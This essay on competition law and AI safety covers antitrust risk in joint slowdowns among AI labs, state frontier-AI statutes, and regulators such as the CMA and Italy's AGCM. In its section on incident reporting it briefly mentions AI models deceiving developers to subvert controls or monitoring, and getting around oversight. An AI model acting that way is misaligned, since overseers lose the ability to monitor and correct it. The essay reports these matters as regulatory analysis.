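| Online Streaming Act (Canada) | Revenue from streaming in Canada | Stop streaming there, or get Washington to object |

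## Competition law and safety agreements between AI developers

Most of the Google and Meta cases are based on abuse of dominance, which concerns the conduct of a single powerful company. Competition law also limits what competitors may agree to with each other, and these limits apply to every frontier developer, including those that control no gateway they could abuse. The limits became a practical issue in 2026, when the heads of leading labs began arguing publicly that the industry should slow down.

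### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for a lab that broke the rules.

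OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures over time and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A cap on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable and push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game it.

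Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and in Kaplan's account of it, labs would "individually" adopt common limits. That word matters because competition law generally treats agreements between competitors more strictly than independent decisions.

### Is it an agreement?

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without a formal deal. Neither law stops a company from deciding on its own to slow down. For example, Anthropic said on the day of OpenAI's post that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model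 to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Common limits that each lab says it adopts individually are harder to classify. In 1939 the US Supreme Court considered a Texas cinema chain that had asked eight film distributors to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. The Court inferred a conspiracy from the way the distributors went along with it, without proof that they had spoken to each other. A public invitation to every frontier lab looks uncomfortably similar, because each lab would know that the others had been asked too.

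Courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, since competitors often react to the same facts in the same way. They look for signs that a company would have acted differently on its own. OpenAI gave such a sign when it argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs aren't left behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer a slower pace. A believable promise from the other labs to slow down would solve this problem, but it would also make the arrangement an agreement.

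On 18 September, four American consumers filed a class action on this theory against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer in the alleged agreement. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement and, according to Stan, that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind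 for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. That seems unfair to Amodei, because a company that asks whether something is legal hasn't necessarily done it. Working together for several weeks is better evidence of contact, but the companies could have spent that time on shared tests, which is very different from agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

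### Does it limit output or innovation?

Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it bans. In 2021 the European Commission applied this to BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. The German carmakers had agreed on tank sizes for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

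A cap on AI would aim to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement kept cars dirtier, but a good aim doesn't make an agreement lawful if its content restricts competition. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to shut about a quarter of their industry's capacity during a crisis. The processors wanted to save the industry, but the court held that the plan restricted competition "by object", meaning that an authority needn't prove its effects. A joint pause in training would probably also restrict competition by object.

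The Court has sometimes accepted that rules with a legitimate public aim fall outside Article 101, as it did in 2002 for a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. Developers could cite that case, but in 2023 the Court ruled that this reasoning does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object.

A cap on capability is easier to defend than a pause, because labs below the cap could keep improving and all labs could compete on price, reliability and products. Kaplan's objections would help the defence at first, since a cap that leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted limits competition less, but they would hurt it at the next stage, because a cap that labs can get around offers little safety in return.

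### Can safety justify it, and who must prove it?

In the EU, the authority or claimant has to prove that an agreement restricts competition. To justify the agreement under Article 101(3), the companies then have to prove that it brings economic or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that the agreement doesn't eliminate competition.

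The consumer condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the Commission accepts benefits to society at large if the people who gain are substantially the same as the customers the agreement harms. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Similarly, people who use AI would benefit if a pause prevented a cyberattack on their electricity grid.

The hard part for the companies is providing evidence. Suppose a six-month cap cost European customers €5 billion in better AI but reduced the chance of a €10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. On paper, that reduction would be worth €10 billion, but the companies would have to justify the one-in-a-thousand figure, and nobody knows how to measure it. They would also have to explain why a law or separate decisions by each lab wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's point about cautious labs falling behind is a good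 answer on separate decisions.

American law leaves less room for safety justifications. For blatant restraints such as price fixing, a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff shows harm to competition, the defendant shows a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit. A safety benefit alone is normally not enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering would endanger the public.

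An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A developer's best way around it is to argue that common safety tests improve competition by helping customers choose between models whose safety they can't judge themselves. This argument works quite well for tests but badly for a pause, whose main purpose is to protect people from harm whether or not they are customers.

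A successful plaintiff collects three times its losses, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount.

### Four kinds of cooperation

In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published an early detailed study of this problem in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. They examined proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law, and suggested ways to reduce the legal risk. One form of cooperation was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause certain work if one model fails. They named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. In some versions of the proposal,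 developers agree to pause among themselves or through a shared auditor. In another, the law requires the pause, which largely removes the antitrust obstacle.

Legal risk depends mainly on how much of their freedom to compete the companies give up.

| Form | What competitors give up | Legal risk | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Some secrecy | Low | Higher if they discuss release dates or product plans |
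| Common test standards | Freedom to test only in their own way | Low to moderate | Higher if the tests shut out smaller developers |
| Cap on capability | Improvement beyond a set level | High | Lower if a government sets the level |
| Joint pause | All improvement for a time | Highest | Lower if a law requires it |

Developers already share some findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one lab discovers that a trick makes models explain how to culture a pathogen, telling the others doesn't reduce competition. In 2014, US agencies took much the same view of sharing information about cyber threats. Telling competitors that its next model will be three months late can reduce competition, because they can then slow their own work.

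Common tests are also fairly safe under competition law. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and incident reporting. But companies have sometimes used safety standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down a rule allowing plastic conduit. A jury found that they had violated the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity in 1988. A test that costs millions to run could exclude small AI developers less obviously.

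### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which companies can expect an authority not to object. The European Commission created one for sustainability standards in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Any competitor must be able to take part in developing the standard, and nobody may force outsiders to comply. Participants must remain free to adopt stricter standards, may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and must give outsiders access to the result. Finally, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less.

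Suppose frontier developers agreed to run the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to publish the scores. Their combined market share would surely exceed 20%, but the test would probably not raise prices much, so the agreement could meet every condition. A cap on capability would fail the last condition because it deliberately holds down quality. This distinction is sensible because a company trying to disguise a cartel as a safety agreement would gain little from publishing test scores.

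The European Commission's list of sustainability aims includes human rights and resilient infrastructure but not AI safety, so the Commission would do better to issue separate guidance. The Commission also considers that Article 101 doesn't apply to agreements whose only aim is to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty. Such a treaty on frontier AI could therefore let labs adopt a cap that they can't agree on by themselves without risking a breach of competition law.

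The United States offers partial protections. Under a 1984 law, since expanded, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face single instead of triple damages, and courts must apply the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. The strongest protection comes from the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to meet threats to national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

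None of these is a safe harbour written for AI safety. The plaintiffs in the September class action say that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had required the companies to coordinate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

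### An obstacle to safety, or a shield for incumbents

The case for an exemption is that competition law deters even harmless cooperation. A lab's lawyers will tell its researchers to avoid a useful conversation if it carries a small chance of triple damages, and nobody outside the lab will learn what they didn't discuss. If the risk of losing control of AI is as serious as Altman and Amodei believe, that caution could do enormous harm.

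Critics suspect the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The leading labs would certainly benefit if they could all spend less on training without losing customers.

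A uniform cap is poorly suited to protecting incumbents from competition, because it stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. The requirement to prove safeguards before passing a threshold is more likely to protect incumbents, particularly if they decide what counts as proof. The critics' strongest objection is therefore to labs writing and enforcing the rules themselves, and OpenAI does not specify in its post who would do either.

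Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. That position seems right for sharing findings and for common tests, where companies mainly lack legal certainty. Guidance can't do much for a pause or a cap, because an agency's letter doesn't bind a court or stop private plaintiffs from suing. A pause or a cap would need a statute or a government that imposes the limit itself. Congress can grant immunity only under American law, and the same labs sell their models in Europe, where the European Commission could still apply Article 101 to a slowdown that the US government had approved.

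## Whether these laws could require safety measures

Competition and media laws already bind some AI developers, and regulators have used them to get explanations, data and opt-outs. Regulators' ability to require safety measures under these laws depends mostly on what the laws are for, because an authority can normally use a power only for the purposes set out in its statute. Some of the laws could support disclosure duties and audits of what companies disclose, but these laws offer almost no basis for requiring a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

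### Four duties from American AI statutes

California's SB 53 was the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely, and most of their provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws target catastrophic risk, which California broadly defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

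Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Each developer writes its own framework, but California can penalise it for not following it. The framework resembles commitments in a competition case, except that it is mandatory.

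Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists deadlines of 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the Illinois deadline is 24 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reportable incidents in New York include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

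Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in American law. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

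Testing before release is the least direct of the four duties. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The laws don't set a safety standard that the model must meet, so a developer that found a serious risk could still release the model if its own framework allowed that.

The table judges whether each regime's purpose would support the same duties. "Partly" means that it could support a narrower version.

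| Regime | Safety framework | Incident reports | Independent audit | Test before release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 102 (EU) | No | No | Partly | No | Its purpose is to stop abuse of market power. An auditor could check only whether the company carries out the remedy for an abuse. |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Its fixed list of duties serves open markets. It requires audited descriptions of consumer profiling, and Google may require certification of rival assistants that want sensitive access to Android. |
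| Conduct requirements (UK) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Users need information to decide how to use a designated service. This could cover failures that affect them, and checks that the information is accurate. |
| Press publishers' right (EU) | No | No | No | No | It protects investment in press publications. |
| Bargaining codes and Australia's charge | No | No | No | No | They exist to get money to news publishers. |
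| Must-carry and prominence rules | No | No | No | No | They protect the range of sources that people see. |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Very large services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including some to public security and health, and pay for yearly audits. They must also assess risks before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. |
| Consumer law (Italy) | Partly | Partly | No | No | It protects consumers' decisions, so companies must disclose what affects those decisions. |

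The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring safety measures, but it concerns the risks of a service that people in the EU use. OpenAI could satisfy it for ChatGPT's search function while running a much more dangerous model internally.

### Ordering Google to publish dangerous-capability tests

Suppose Google tests how much the model behind AI Mode helps a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and the CMA orders it to publish the result.

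The CMA could probably show a link to search, the activity for which it designated Google, because the model is part of the search service. Showing that the requirement serves a statutory objective would be harder. The fair dealing objective doesn't fit, because Google doesn't treat users unfairly by having a capable model. The open choices objective fits only loosely. The trust and transparency objective fits best, because it concerns what users know about the service.

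But reading a test result would not make someone looking up train times any safer. If AI Mode could help a stranger grow a pathogen, the user would be in just as much danger after switching to another search engine. Some people do prefer to use responsible companies, and the CMA might rely on that, but the same argument would let it demand Google's carbon emissions figures. A court would probably want a closer connection to search.

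The CMA must also consider the likely benefits for consumers. For the publisher rule, the benefits it counted included easier checking of sources and fairer competition between AI services. Preventing a pandemic would also benefit consumers, but publishing a test result would help prevent one only if the publicity made Google more careful.

The order would then have to fit a permitted type. The closest is the type used for the publisher rule's information duties, which covers only the provision of information. It might allow a requirement to publish a short statement of test results, but it would not allow a requirement to run the tests. If Google stopped testing, it would have nothing to publish, so the order could discourage testing.

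To show that its order was proportionate, the CMA would have to explain what the order added. California law presumably already requires Google to publish summaries of its risk assessments, which anyone in Britain can read online. The order would therefore add little cost for Google, but also little benefit. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which dangerous tasks the model does well. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The CMA could allow redactions on the same terms.

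The order would bind only Google, and the CMA could bind other developers only by designating each of them first. The CMA dropped its factuality metrics partly because of this limit, and the problem is worse for safety disclosure. If a bad score put people off AI Mode, they might move to an assistant whose developer tested less and published nothing. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can also use whichever available model helps most, so disclosure by one company does little to reduce the danger.

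A narrower order would have a much better chance. The CMA could require Google to explain how it tests AI Overviews for dangerous medical advice, and to disclose serious failures. The people at risk would be Google's users, and the information would help them decide when to rely on an answer.

### Treating another law's breach as evidence of abuse

A competition authority that can't create a safety duty might still act against a company that breaks a safety duty set by another law. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took this approach with privacy law in 2019. It found that Facebook, which had over 95% of the daily users of private social networks in Germany, had abused its dominance. Facebook had done so by combining users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without the valid consent that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.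 According to van de Waerdt (2024), in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the authority also argued that this hurt competition, because companies that obeyed the GDPR couldn't build a comparable dataset.

Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) reports that critics objected that competition law was not a general instrument for solving data protection problems. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice sided with the Bundeskartellamt on its powers, holding that a GDPR breach can be a "vital clue" that a dominant company is not competing by normal methods. The competition authority must consult the data protection regulator and can't depart from that regulator's decisions on the conduct. If the regulator doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the authority can continue.

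The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a dominant developer skipped the risk tests that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires, and so released its model four months before competitors who ran them. A competition authority could argue that the developer gained its lead by breaking the law, and could fine it up to 10% of its turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

This only works against a dominant company, and only where another law already contains the safety duty. A breach of that duty doesn't prove abuse by itself. Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity?*, point out that the Court made it one factor among several, whereas the German approach had treated any further weighing of competitive interests as unnecessary. *Getting clued into the interplay between data protection regulation and competition law* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) reads the judgment as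 an implicit reprimand to the Bundeskartellamt for overstretching its powers. Van de Waerdt, more optimistic, thinks the European Commission could use the same reasoning. The Court did confirm the power, but an authority still has to show why the breach matters to competition. That would be fairly easy if a developer saved four months by skipping tests, but hard if it ran every test and filed an incident report a week late.

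Competition law might apply more easily to lying to a safety regulator. In 2012 the Court upheld a finding that the drug company AstraZeneca had abused its dominance by misleading patent offices to get longer protection. A dominant developer that hid bad test results from a regulator in order to launch sooner would be doing something similar.

### Accepting promises that go further than an order

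Companies sometimes offer more than an authority could impose in order to end an investigation. The main EU judgment on this concerns De Beers, the world's largest supplier of rough diamonds, which had agreed to buy $800 million of them a year from Alrosa, the second largest. After the Commission objected, the companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million a year. The Commission instead accepted a promise from De Beers alone to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009.

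Alrosa sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision as disproportionate, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2010. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010), the Commission only has to check that commitments address the concerns it has expressed to the companies. A company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could order.

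Google could therefore offer yearly outside audits of its AI to close the Commission's case on AI search. Those audits would address the Commission's concerns if they checked whether Google's models respect publishers' opt-outs. Checking whether the models help people build weapons is unrelated to those concerns, so the Commission would have no ground to press for it and Google would have little reason to offer it. A safety measure would have to serve competition as well, or be added to commitments that do.

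The rights of other companies set a further limit. The film company Paramount had promised to stop honouring clauses that gave broadcasters exclusive territories, which cost the French broadcaster Canal+ its exclusivity. In *Groupe Canal + v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision accepting that promise because it made Canal+'s contractual rights meaningless. A promise to withhold a model until an auditor approved it could raise the same problem if business customers already had contracts for access.

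The Canal+ judgment also helps authorities. Canal+ argued that the Commission was bypassing EU lawmakers, who were still working on a law about geo-blocking (restricting online services by country). The Court replied that an unfinished law doesn't reduce the Commission's existing powers. By the same logic, a competition authority with a genuine competition concern doesn't have to wait for an AI bill to pass.

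Courts review commitment decisions lightly, which makes commitments convenient for authorities but worries some scholars. Cengiz (2011) argues that the standard in the Alrosa case doesn't protect enough against misuse of powers, and Cavicchi thinks the main remaining check is the Commission's self-restraint. Their worry seems justified for AI safety, because if an authority obtained a safety promise in private talks about something else, no parliament would have debated it and outsiders would not know what the company got in return.

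### Attaching conditions to mergers

An authority can approve a merger on conditions. In 2020, for example, the Commission cleared Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit after Google promised not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years. Van de Waerdt notes that the Commission was concerned about data as a barrier to competitors, even though the promise looks like a privacy rule. The Commission had treated data in much the same way when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014.

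A safety condition would likewise have to repair some harm to competition. In the rare case where two merging labs had competed to publish the most thorough safety tests, a promise to keep publishing them might preserve something customers valued.

Governments have more freedom than competition authorities to require safety measures. EU law lets member states intervene in mergers to protect public security or media plurality. British ministers can intervene on a short list of public interest grounds. They added public health emergencies to the list in 2020 and could add AI safety with Parliament's approval.

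The more practical limit is that leading labs have grown mainly through investment and partnerships. In 2024 and 2025 the CMA decided that Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review. The Commission did examine the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI software company, although the deal fell below the EU's thresholds. Italy's competition authority had referred it, as Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* explains, and the Commission cleared it without conditions.

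### What Italy got from DeepSeek

Italy's AGCM has come closer than any other competition authority to a safety measure for a chatbot. It used consumer law, which it also enforces and which applies whether or not a company has market power.

In April 2025 the AGCM opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, answers that contain inaccurate, misleading or invented information. DeepSeek had displayed the disclaimer "Generated by AI, for reference only" in English even when users wrote in Italian. The companies have no office outside China, and the AGCM published its notice in its bulletin in June after they failed to respond to it directly. They then cooperated, and in December the AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, in return for binding commitments with no time limit (AGCM, 2025).

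DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and another on the sign-up page. It also promised warnings inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and a full Italian translation of its terms of use. To reduce the hallucinations themselves, it promised to filter bad data out of training, fine-tune the model on specially written questions and answers, penalise invented answers during reinforcement learning, and ground answers in authoritative sources.

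The AGCM said that DeepSeek's warnings and translation were enough to meet its complaint, but it especially welcomed the company's technical promise. It made that promise binding, although the complaint didn't require it. An order imposing the same measure would be hard to defend under a law about informing consumers.

The technical promise may be nearly unenforceable, though. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the text of the commitments, gives no target or baseline for the number of hallucinations, and it describes several of the measures as already done. DeepSeek also writes its own compliance report. An official can quickly check that a banner is there, but would have to test the model repeatedly to find out whether it invents fewer court cases than before. The AGCM can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking its commitments, and can suspend its business for up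 to 30 days for repeated breaches. Collecting a fine from a company based only in China could be difficult.

The case also started an argument about jurisdiction. When the AGCM asked AGCOM, the communications regulator, for an opinion, AGCOM declined. It considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM replied that DeepSeek often answers without searching. To show this, its officials typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how the user was. The Commission's later decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine gives AGCOM's view some support, at least when a chatbot's search function is on.

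By April 2026 the AGCM had closed similar cases against NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots, and the French developer Mistral. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that both agreed to clearer warnings. DeepSeek is the only company it mentions as promising to invest in reducing hallucinations.

### Are these laws worth using for safety?

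The main attraction of using these laws is that the powers already exist and the fines are large. New York's AI law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and Illinois has the same limits. Such fines would barely affect Google. Competition authorities can impose far larger ones, and their investigators have long experience of getting information from unwilling companies, as in the French case over Bard. This argument is weaker in the EU, where the AI Act already has sizeable fines, than in places with small penalties or no AI law.

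However, market power is a poor proxy for the risk of catastrophic misuse, since one malicious user may be enough. The CMA designated Google because of its position in search, which has no bearing on whether Gemini can help someone write malware. Market power is a reasonable proxy for harms that grow with the number of users, because bad medical advice at the top of Google's results will reach far more people than the same advice from an obscure chatbot. The revenue thresholds in the American statutes are also crude, but those laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, which is closer to measuring capability.

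A start-up with a highly capable model but few customers would also escape, because it has no market power to abuse. The AI statutes have a milder form of this problem, since their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

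Consumer law partly fills the gap because it applies to companies of any size that serve consumers, even if their products are free, as DeepSeek's chatbot is. Large platforms can also pass safety conditions on to small developers. Google's certification scheme for sensitive Android features, for example, will cover a start-up's assistant as well as ChatGPT. Neither consumer law nor platform conditions help much with a model that people can download and run on their own computers.

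Finally, courts can strike down a measure if an authority used its powers for a purpose they were not meant to serve. British courts have long held that public bodies must use their powers to promote the aims of the statute that grants them, and EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers. In Meta and Canal+, the EU Court of Justice tolerated some overlap with other policies, but in both cases the authority had also raised a competition concern.

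An authority interested in safety would therefore do best to start from a harm that its own statute covers. If a company advertises a model as safe while hiding test results that suggest otherwise, it misleads its customers, and consumer law can deal with that directly. But the company could respond by testing less so that it has nothing to hide, and preventing that would take a law that requires the tests.
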